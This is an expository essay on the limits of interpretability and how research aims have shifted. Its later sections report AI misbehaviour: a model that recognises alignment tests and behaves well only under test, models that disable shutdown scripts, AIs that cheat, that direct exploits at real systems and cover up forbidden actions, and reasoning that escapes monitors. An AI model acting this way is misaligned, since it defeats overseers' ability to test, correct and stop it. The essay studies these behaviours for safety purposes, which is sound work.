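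The guarantees are narrow. For the digit network, each circuit's guarantee covered only three images and versions of them in which each pixel changed by at most 0.01. Even then, the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the full network's by up to 2, enough to change that digit's odds against another by a factor of about seven. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A guarantee over a wider region may therefore require a circuit with almost every neuron, which no longer simplifies the network.

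Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. A computes x₂, B and C both compute x₁, D and E both compute whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and F is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1, so its output equals x₂. All the circuits in the table below give this output on every input.

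| Circuit | What can still go |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | F can go, but A can't go by itself |
| A, B, C | no single component, but B and C can go together |
| B, D | nothing |
| A | nothing, and no circuit is smaller |

Weaker guarantees need fewer checks. For n components, the halving method takes a number of checks that grows with log n, while ensuring that no single component can be removed may take on the order of n² checks. To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues collected groups of components that break the network when removed together. Under certain conditions, every valid circuit must include at least one member of each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. For some digit images, a circuit found by removing components one at a time matched this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. Finding the smallest circuit is thus possible in some networks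 of this size, although it is intractable in general.

Scale remains the main obstacle. A language model with a billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than the digit network, which has 10,479. Verifiers are improving quickly but can't yet handle such models. Ladner and Althoff met a similar limit when they tried to extend their certified bounds on sparse autoencoders beyond one layer.

A weaker guarantee is available for larger models. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of its examples and keep only the components on which the runs consistently agree. Suppose each run drops 90% of the examples and a component appears in more than 90% of runs. Their formula then guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that the component would stay in the circuit after any four additions, deletions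 or substitutions of examples.

Anani and colleagues applied this to image models and GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers the circuit's stability, not its faithfulness, so a mistake that the underlying method made on every subset would also be certified.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

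Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all functions that programs can compute or for none. People sometimes cite this result, known as Rice's theorem, as proof that nobody can know what a neural network will do, but Rice's proof depends on programs that may run forever.

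A network with fixed weights always stops after a fixed number of steps. If its inputs have a bounded length, there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle check the network's output on each one. If the inputs are real numbers in a bounded range, a ReLU network still has finitely many linear regions, and the computer could examine those one by one. In both cases, it is therefore decidable whether any input leads to a forbidden output.

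Decidable questions can still be infeasible to answer in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A machine that tested a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years to test them all.

A language model that can write, store and reread any amount of text could in principle act as a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will ever produce a given output. The question becomes decidable when running time or memory is limited, as it is in every real system.

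Even when computation is unbounded, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and programmers regularly prove facts about particular ones. The theorem also concerns only which function a program computes, so it doesn't rule out explaining how a given network computes its function.

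## How long a complete explanation would have to be

Even if finding explanations took no effort, a complete explanation of a large network might be too long for anyone to use. Lillicrap and Kording made this argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), before most of today's interpretability tools existed. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. But training produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

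### A short recipe with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to how much a network has to learn. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, although people have long tried to condense the game into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest would still improve the player's game a lot.

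Recognising objects takes a different kind of knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and many such details about each. No general principle implies these details, so a system that knows them has to store them.

Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the one physics has for gases. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of what it does. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for gases because atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. The weights of a trained network aren't interchangeable either, and training has adjusted each of them.

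All this is conjecture. As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording point out that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable. They accept that somebody may find a suitable language for describing trained networks, but suggest looking for a proof that this is impossible.

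### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a shortest description precise. The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

Most functions have no short program, because there are too few short programs to go round. The number of programs with at most k bits is

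1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

A function that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, so a table of its answers takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs have 1,000 bits or less, so fewer than one in eight million of these functions can be described by a program at least 24 bits shorter than its table.

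Training doesn't pick functions at random, so this argument alone doesn't determine how compressible a particular network is. *The Limits of AI Explainability*, by Shrisha Rao, tries to derive limits for all models. Its central theorem states that if an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, the two must differ on at least one input. This follows almost immediately from defining simplicity by the length of the shortest program. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's.

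The theorem does not determine how large the error is. An explanation might be wrong on one prompt in 10⁹⁴, and whether that matters depends on the prompt. The theorem also does not determine how K(f) compares with the number of parameters. The modular addition network has more than 220,000 parameters, but one line of code can compute its answers.

Random yes-or-no functions of n bits resist short explanations, but less than another of Rao's theorems implies. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers almost certainly gets at least a quarter of them wrong. But with n = 20, when there are about a million answers, listing 60% of them and guessing "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

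Rao also argues that the length of an explanation of a function with a limited slope grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is true of the functions that are hardest to explain, but not of all functions with a limited slope. A constant function is one of them, and a single number describes it. A single number is also enough to explain any of these functions within a region so small that the output barely changes, so an explanation of one output can be far shorter than an explanation of the whole model.

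### Short programs that explain nothing

A short program can also be useless as an explanation. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly, so the Kolmogorov complexity of perfect Go is tiny. But the program would take an impossibly long time to run. Michael Winer of ARC makes a similar point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) about AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. A short program can contain this complete description, but using it means training AlphaZero again.

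Knowledge about balloons comes from the world and can't be derived from a short program by any amount of computation. The rules of Go are enough to derive knowledge about the game, but doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. Winer suggests that a good description of AlphaZero's structure might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. A person who wants to predict AlphaZero's moves needs a program near the fast end of that series, and that program may be very long.

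The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result without doing about as much work as the process itself. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball uses this idea to argue that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, and quotes Wolfram's view that we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of them. If a network were irreducible, nobody could predict its output without in effect running it, so complete understanding would be impossible even if the network had a short description. But Ball doesn't show that trained networks are irreducible, and the modular addition network isn't, at least with respect to its answers. A large network may contain both reducible and irreducible processes.

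### Two and a half years of reading

Researchers can estimate how long a complete explanation of a model's stored facts would have to be. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people whose details, such as birth date, university and employer, were chosen at random. Specifying a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and specifying all of one person's details takes about 48. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy in reproducing the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

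At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At six bytes a word, that is about 330 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without pause would need about two and a half years to read them.

Later work gives a higher figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in a 2025 study that separated memorisation from generalisation. The table shows how the estimate for 8 billion parameters changes with the assumptions.

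| Assumption | Stored content | Words | Reading time without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per parameter | 1 GB | 170 million | 1.3 years |
| 2 bits per parameter | 2 GB | 330 million | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 GB | 600 million | 4.6 years |
| 2 bits per parameter, in ordinary prose | 2 GB | more than 23 billion | about 180 years |

Every row except the last assumes text with no redundancy, in which each byte carries eight bits of new information. Such text would look like random characters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that density, 16 billion bits would fill more than 23 billion words.

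The estimate also assumes that the model has stored as much knowledge as it can. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. A complete explanation of these models may not be any shorter, though, since it would also have to cover any junk they had memorised.

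Real facts have patterns that a description could use to save space. For example, a person's employer makes some home cities much more likely than others. The counting argument shows that random facts rarely allow even a small saving, since fewer than one set in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than a plain list. However, the estimate leaves out everything the model does with the facts, such as grammar or arithmetic.

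With these qualifications, the estimate supports Lillicrap and Kording's argument. A complete account has to predict the model's answer to every question, including when an obscure person was born, so it must contain the birth date or something from which the date follows. If a model with a trillion parameters were filled to a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, a complete account of it would take over 300 years to read, even without redundancy.

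A hundred readers could divide the 330 million words among themselves and finish in under ten days, rather than the two and a half years one reader would need, but none of them would then understand the model. People usually want one person to grasp how the parts fit together. Whether one person can do so depends on whether the items in the long part of the explanation are separate or connected.

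### Keeping the facts in a table

If a complete explanation is mostly a list of facts, people could understand the machinery and leave the facts in a table, just as an engineer can understand a database program without reading the records. Lillicrap and Kording propose a division into compact principles and incompressible data, though their principles are those of learning.

A complete description can be much longer than the part worth understanding. A million random bits have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, but "it's random" conveys everything important about them. Computer scientists have a measure called sophistication that counts only the bits needed to describe a string's structure, not the bits needed to pick it out from other strings with the same structure. A model full of unrelated facts could have very high complexity and much lower sophistication.

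When, though, is a table an acceptable explanation? In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the answer depends on a total measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that returns "true" for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. The table shows how noticing patterns in the circuit reduces this total.

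| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which is usually true | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete pattern makes one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, and "this or its opposite" is always true.

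By this standard, a table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. Listing a random biography takes 48 bits and removes 48 bits of surprise, so no explanation can have a lower total than the list. For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule for adding takes very few. Explaining the modular addition network with a table would therefore miss what it learned. ARC uses the same accounting to decide whether it has fully understood one of its tiny AlgZoo networks.

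In a real model, the facts and the machinery may be hard to separate. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that knowledge must be packed compactly across all layers, and models without any MLP layers came close to the same 2 bits per parameter. The table may therefore not be stored in any one place. Some entries would not be facts in the usual sense. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) gives the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. A weight may encode this number, and the only explanation for it may be that it fits how games tend to turn out.

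Moving details into a table works best for recall and less well for skills. A reader can follow an explanation without knowing a particular birth date, but if playing Go well depends on a long tail of rules that modify one another, moving those rules into a table removes much of what the reader wanted to know. For recall, a person could understand how a model finds and uses a fact, a mechanism that covers a whole class of inputs, and a computer could look up the fact itself. Together they could predict the answer, although neither could do so alone.

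### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn. The code for training is short, and people who understand it can change it and build new systems. Simon and colleagues develop this idea in their programme for a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics". They don't intend the theory to describe every detail, since it would then be like a map as big as the place it shows, and of little use. They compare the theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

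Such a theory would explain why training works, and it already helps engineers transfer training settings from small models to large ones. But it would not explain how a particular trained model produces one answer rather than another.

Adding the training data would close this gap in principle, since the code, the data and the random choices made in training determine the weights, but the explanation would no longer be short. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They would then still have to work out how training turned that text into weights, and the only known way to do that accurately is to run the training.

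Sarkar also argues that people can absorb only a limited amount from any explanation, so explanations have to omit more as models grow. This is less of a problem when explaining a single answer, which need not depend on everything the model has learned. But even one token requires about 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model.

### Letting machines read the explanation

Computers may be able to handle explanations that are too long for people. In automated interpretability, AI systems run experiments on a network's components, write explanations and test them. Cammarata proposes doing this with large numbers of AI agents, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Lillicrap and Kording anticipated something like this in 2019, when they wrote that perhaps only superhuman entities built with future AI could understand a trained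 network.

Short labels can't completely explain a model. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and about 1.3 million neurons. Describing every neuron in 20 words would take 26 million words, which a person could read in about ten weeks without stopping. But at 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size can store more than a billion words' worth of facts, or about 870 words per neuron. If it stores anywhere near that much, the labels leave out most of that information. They would serve as an index, and an AI system could write longer entries when someone needed them.

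With a good index, a person could ask why a model gave a certain answer and get an account short enough to follow. They would understand only some of the model's outputs and mechanisms, and would have to trust the AI system that selected them. Experiments can test the account's predictions, but it is much harder to check whether the AI system left out something important, because that would require knowing the rest of the explanation.

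### Explanations built for estimation

ARC goes further and does not require anyone to read the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want with ARC's aim of "full, algorithmic understanding". An algorithm would take the explanation as input and estimate something about the model, such as how often it will fail badly. According to a summary of *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people.

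ARC's heuristic explanations resemble the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, but where a proof has to allow for the worst case, a heuristic explanation assumes that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody knows of a pattern that would make zeros more or less common, so a tenth is the best estimate until someone finds one. On small transformers that return the largest of several numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

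The most developed example is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average can instead be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically miss that by about 0.06.

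Wu and colleagues extend this to whole networks. They summarise each layer's activations by their averages, by how pairs vary together and, for more accuracy, by further numbers called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. They then use the weights to calculate each layer's summary from the previous one, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which may never appear in a sample.

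An algorithm that predicts a network's average output without running the network provides a kind of understanding that doesn't depend on compression. It works even when the weights are random and have no short description beyond "they're random", and it uses all of them. It doesn't predict the output on any particular input, so it doesn't give even a computer a complete understanding of the network. People get only a number and the reasons for trusting the method.

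Trained networks will be much harder. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction, where trained networks are the step still to come. Training creates connections between parts of a network, and an estimate that treats them as unrelated can be badly wrong. ARC hopes to record this structure as training adds it. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

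Facts about the world are a problem for this approach too, because analysing a model's weights can't establish how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. Winer proposes measuring such facts by sampling and analysing only the model mechanistically, since the model, unlike the world, may have been shaped by training to fool its developers.

ARC also expects that explaining every aspect of a model's behaviour well will be too difficult, so it wants to concentrate on behaviours that could be catastrophic. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one reader objected that concentrating on them may be the hardest part. Training directs a network's limited capacity towards whatever improves its performance. A hidden intention to deceive may contribute nothing to performance, so an explanation of limited size would need some other way to reserve room for it.

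In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that even a model with trillions of parameters has an explanation that would predict its behaviour about as well as physicists predict physical systems. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

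## Complete and partial understanding as research aims

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once aimed to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was prioritizing narrower problems, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. Both teams changed priorities mainly because of slow progress and what newer models had started to do. Neither claimed that complete understanding is impossible.

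### Amodei's target for 2027

In 2025, Amodei compared Anthropic's long-term aim to building a precise MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or a vulnerability to jailbreaks, adjust its training, and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

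That was more ambitious than Amodei's own forecast. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He feared this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the team had found perhaps 3%. A scan could still detect most problems if they involved the features that are easiest to find, but nobody knew whether they would.

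The target is weaker than complete understanding. A scan that found 19 of a model's 20 serious problems would meet it, even if the one it missed was the most dangerous.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition algorithm with colleagues, runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team changed its aim. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. SAEs still left substantial errors, and networks compensated for ablated components, which made experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use outside tools, so there was far more computation to explain. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use.

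The team's overall impression was that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also help performance. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rest. Lillicrap and Kording had said something similar about the rules for playing Go well.

Meanwhile, newer models had made partial understanding more useful. Some of them recognised when they were being tested or cheated on tasks, so researchers could study behaviour they had previously only speculated about.

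The new approach starts from a goal for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. The team adopted this approach partly because of its experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 it had tried to lower their reconstruction error without knowing what a lower error would make possible. It learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks.

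The team's main example comes from Anthropic. On existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model was recognising the tests and deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests:

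v = h(test) − h(real user)

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nobody had to explain how Sonnet recognises a test, and SAEs did no better than this one vector. But the 8% doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests were artificial and the subtraction only partly solved the problem. Subtracting the vector might also have caused some of the misconduct, if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on the choice of vector. Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%.

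Another of the team's examples needed no access to a model's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that the system would shut it down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion over conflicting instructions doesn't explain every model's behaviour.

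Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team previously focused on a long-term effort to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how those components produce behaviour. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on model cognition and how training generalises.

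One reason for the change is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As a result, people who read only what a model writes may miss more problems, so Lindsey's team wants to develop monitors that inspect activations.

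Another reason to seek partial understanding is that there is more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AIs have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision. Tools such as natural language autoencoders can suggest answers without explaining the whole network.

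Google DeepMind's announcement is some evidence that complete understanding isn't feasible, because a capable team had worked towards it and found the results disappointing. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, so someone could accept all of them and still expect the larger project to succeed eventually. Anthropic's new priorities are also closer to Amodei's target than the old ones were, since he wanted the scans mainly to catch misbehaviour.

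### The case for continuing

Many researchers still work on reverse engineering, the equivalent of 100 to 200 people full-time according to the entry *Reverse engineering* in an online review of AI safety research. The entry lists Lucius Bushnaq, Atticus Geiger and Chris Olah among them.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A model's behaviour often fits more than one hypothesis about, for example, whether it is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

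Gao thinks researchers can measure their progress, too. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests they can devise, so they use weaker tests and tighten them as the methods improve. The circuit published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. In weight-sparse transformers, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer work had an advantage, because Gao and colleagues trained new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. Gao hopes better tests could lead to a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

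The DeepMind team would judge such work by whether it helps with practical tasks, and Gao by how faithfully the explanations match the model. Either standard can mislead. A steering vector can do well on a practical task for reasons nobody understands and then fail on the next model. A faithful account of a tiny network may never help with a large one.

One reader of Gao's essay added that partial methods may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may still be deceptive in a way the probe misses. The reader thinks a more complete understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the deception. This is plausible, but each gap in the explanation reduces the advantage, because training could move the behaviour into whatever the explanation leaves out.

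Other critics object to choosing research by its expected payoff. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that looking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

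Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, citing the readable circuits and other structure researchers have already found. Cammarata's later work at the company gives a more specific reason for optimism. If most neurons already have one main job, researchers can study a model's own parts instead of a dictionary that reconstructs them imperfectly, which would remove one of the obstacles the DeepMind team listed. Other obstacles remain, including backup components and the length of the tasks that models now carry out. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

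### Finding a problem and ruling one out

How much understanding researchers need depends on what they want to establish.

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Find a problem | One correct lead that other evidence can confirm |
| Explain one incident | The main causes in that case, and evidence against the likely alternatives |
| Monitor a model in use | Few misses and few false alarms across everything it does |
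| Show that a problem is absent | Coverage of every part of the model that could produce it |

A tool that is often wrong can still help investigators find a problem. Suppose it suggests ten explanations for a model's odd behaviour, and each has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Investigators can test all ten and discard the wrong ones. Anthropic got this kind of lead from an activation readout when it investigated Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian.

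Monitoring requires greater accuracy. Suppose ten out of a million conversations involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will find nine real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. It could still be useful as a first filter if a slower, more accurate method checks whatever it flags.

Showing that a problem is absent is harder still. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit, and that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to

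(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

With 90% coverage, the same calculation gives 1.1%. Both figures depend on the assumption that the team would recognise the circuit if it examined the components containing it. They are also too low if training has moved the behaviour into parts of the model that researchers seldom examine. Barez and colleagues recommend that such a team state which components it examined, rather than claim that the model has no deception circuit.

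Researchers may not need to understand a network completely to cover everything that matters. To rule out a hidden plan, for example, they don't need to know every birth date the model has stored, but they do need some assurance that the parts they skip can't produce the behaviour. The DeepMind team is open to bounding the effects of a network's messier rules instead of explaining them. This may be difficult, since Gross and colleagues found that worst-case error bounds can become too loose to be useful even in one-layer transformers.

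### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is still worth having as one safeguard among several. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also criticised the field for concentrating on a few narrow ideas about how it could help, such as reverse-engineering a model completely to be sure it contains no deception. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described the more modest aim of identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and letting other techniques fill the gaps.

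Repeated checks would close only some of those gaps. Suppose a tool can detect nine concepts in ten, and detects each of those 90% of the times the model uses it. A single check then finds a randomly chosen concept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Two independent checks raise this to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, but no number of checks can raise it above 90%, because the tool never detects the remaining tenth of concepts, which might include deception.

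The evidence supports Nanda's doubts about reliability. No current method comes close to the coverage that a claim of absence needs.

Interpretability is worth adding to other safeguards if it catches problems they miss. If three safeguards each miss 20% of problems, and their failures are independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of problems get past all three. But if 5% of problems defeat all three, the combined miss rate is at least 5%. A model that recognises tests, for instance, could defeat many behavioural tests at once. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports Nanda, because changing the model's activations exposed behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. Adding a second interpretability tool may help less than adding the first, since a probe and an SAE that read the same activations could miss the same thing.

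### Six orientations and an untested assumption

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues sort the field into six research orientations. The table includes their own ratings of how well each scales to large models and how well it would hold up against a deceptive model.

| Orientation | What researchers try to do | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve specific safety problems with partial understanding | High | Medium |
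| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape what training will produce | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Use AI systems to find and explain mechanisms | Medium | Low |

The categories overlap. For example, a team that uses a simple probe as an early warning during training is taking a pragmatic approach and also tracking the network over time.

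Ambitious interpretability gets the best rating for deception and one of the two worst for scalability. The deception rating reflects what a complete explanation would offer, since nobody has one for a large model. Even thorough reverse-engineering can leave gaps. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third later found both teams' explanations incomplete.

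The survey's main question is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez and colleagues conclude that many researchers have assumed it does, but that the assumption is largely untested. They see interpretability as one layer of protection alongside behavioural tests and safety training.

Researchers have used activations to detect hidden behaviour that standard behavioural tests can miss in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. But simpler methods often do as well or better. For example, prompting often controls a model's behaviour more effectively than changing its activations. Steering vectors also often work less well on related tasks than on the ones researchers derived them from. Tools such as activation oracles have so far brought no clear gains for AI agents that investigate other models.

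Developers can also make a model safer without understanding its internals. In one study the survey describes, researchers removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted attempts to teach them this material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it.

Interpretability could make people less safe by giving them false confidence. For example, a steering vector can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any sign that it has failed. Barez and colleagues also warn that waiting for complete understanding before releasing a model could delay useful applications and lessons from real use. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

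Audits of models with deliberately planted flaws come closest to a direct test of the survey's question, because researchers can compare investigators who have interpretability tools with those who don't. But the DeepMind team points out that investigators in one of the best-known audits had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. Such documents might not exist for a flaw that nobody planted.
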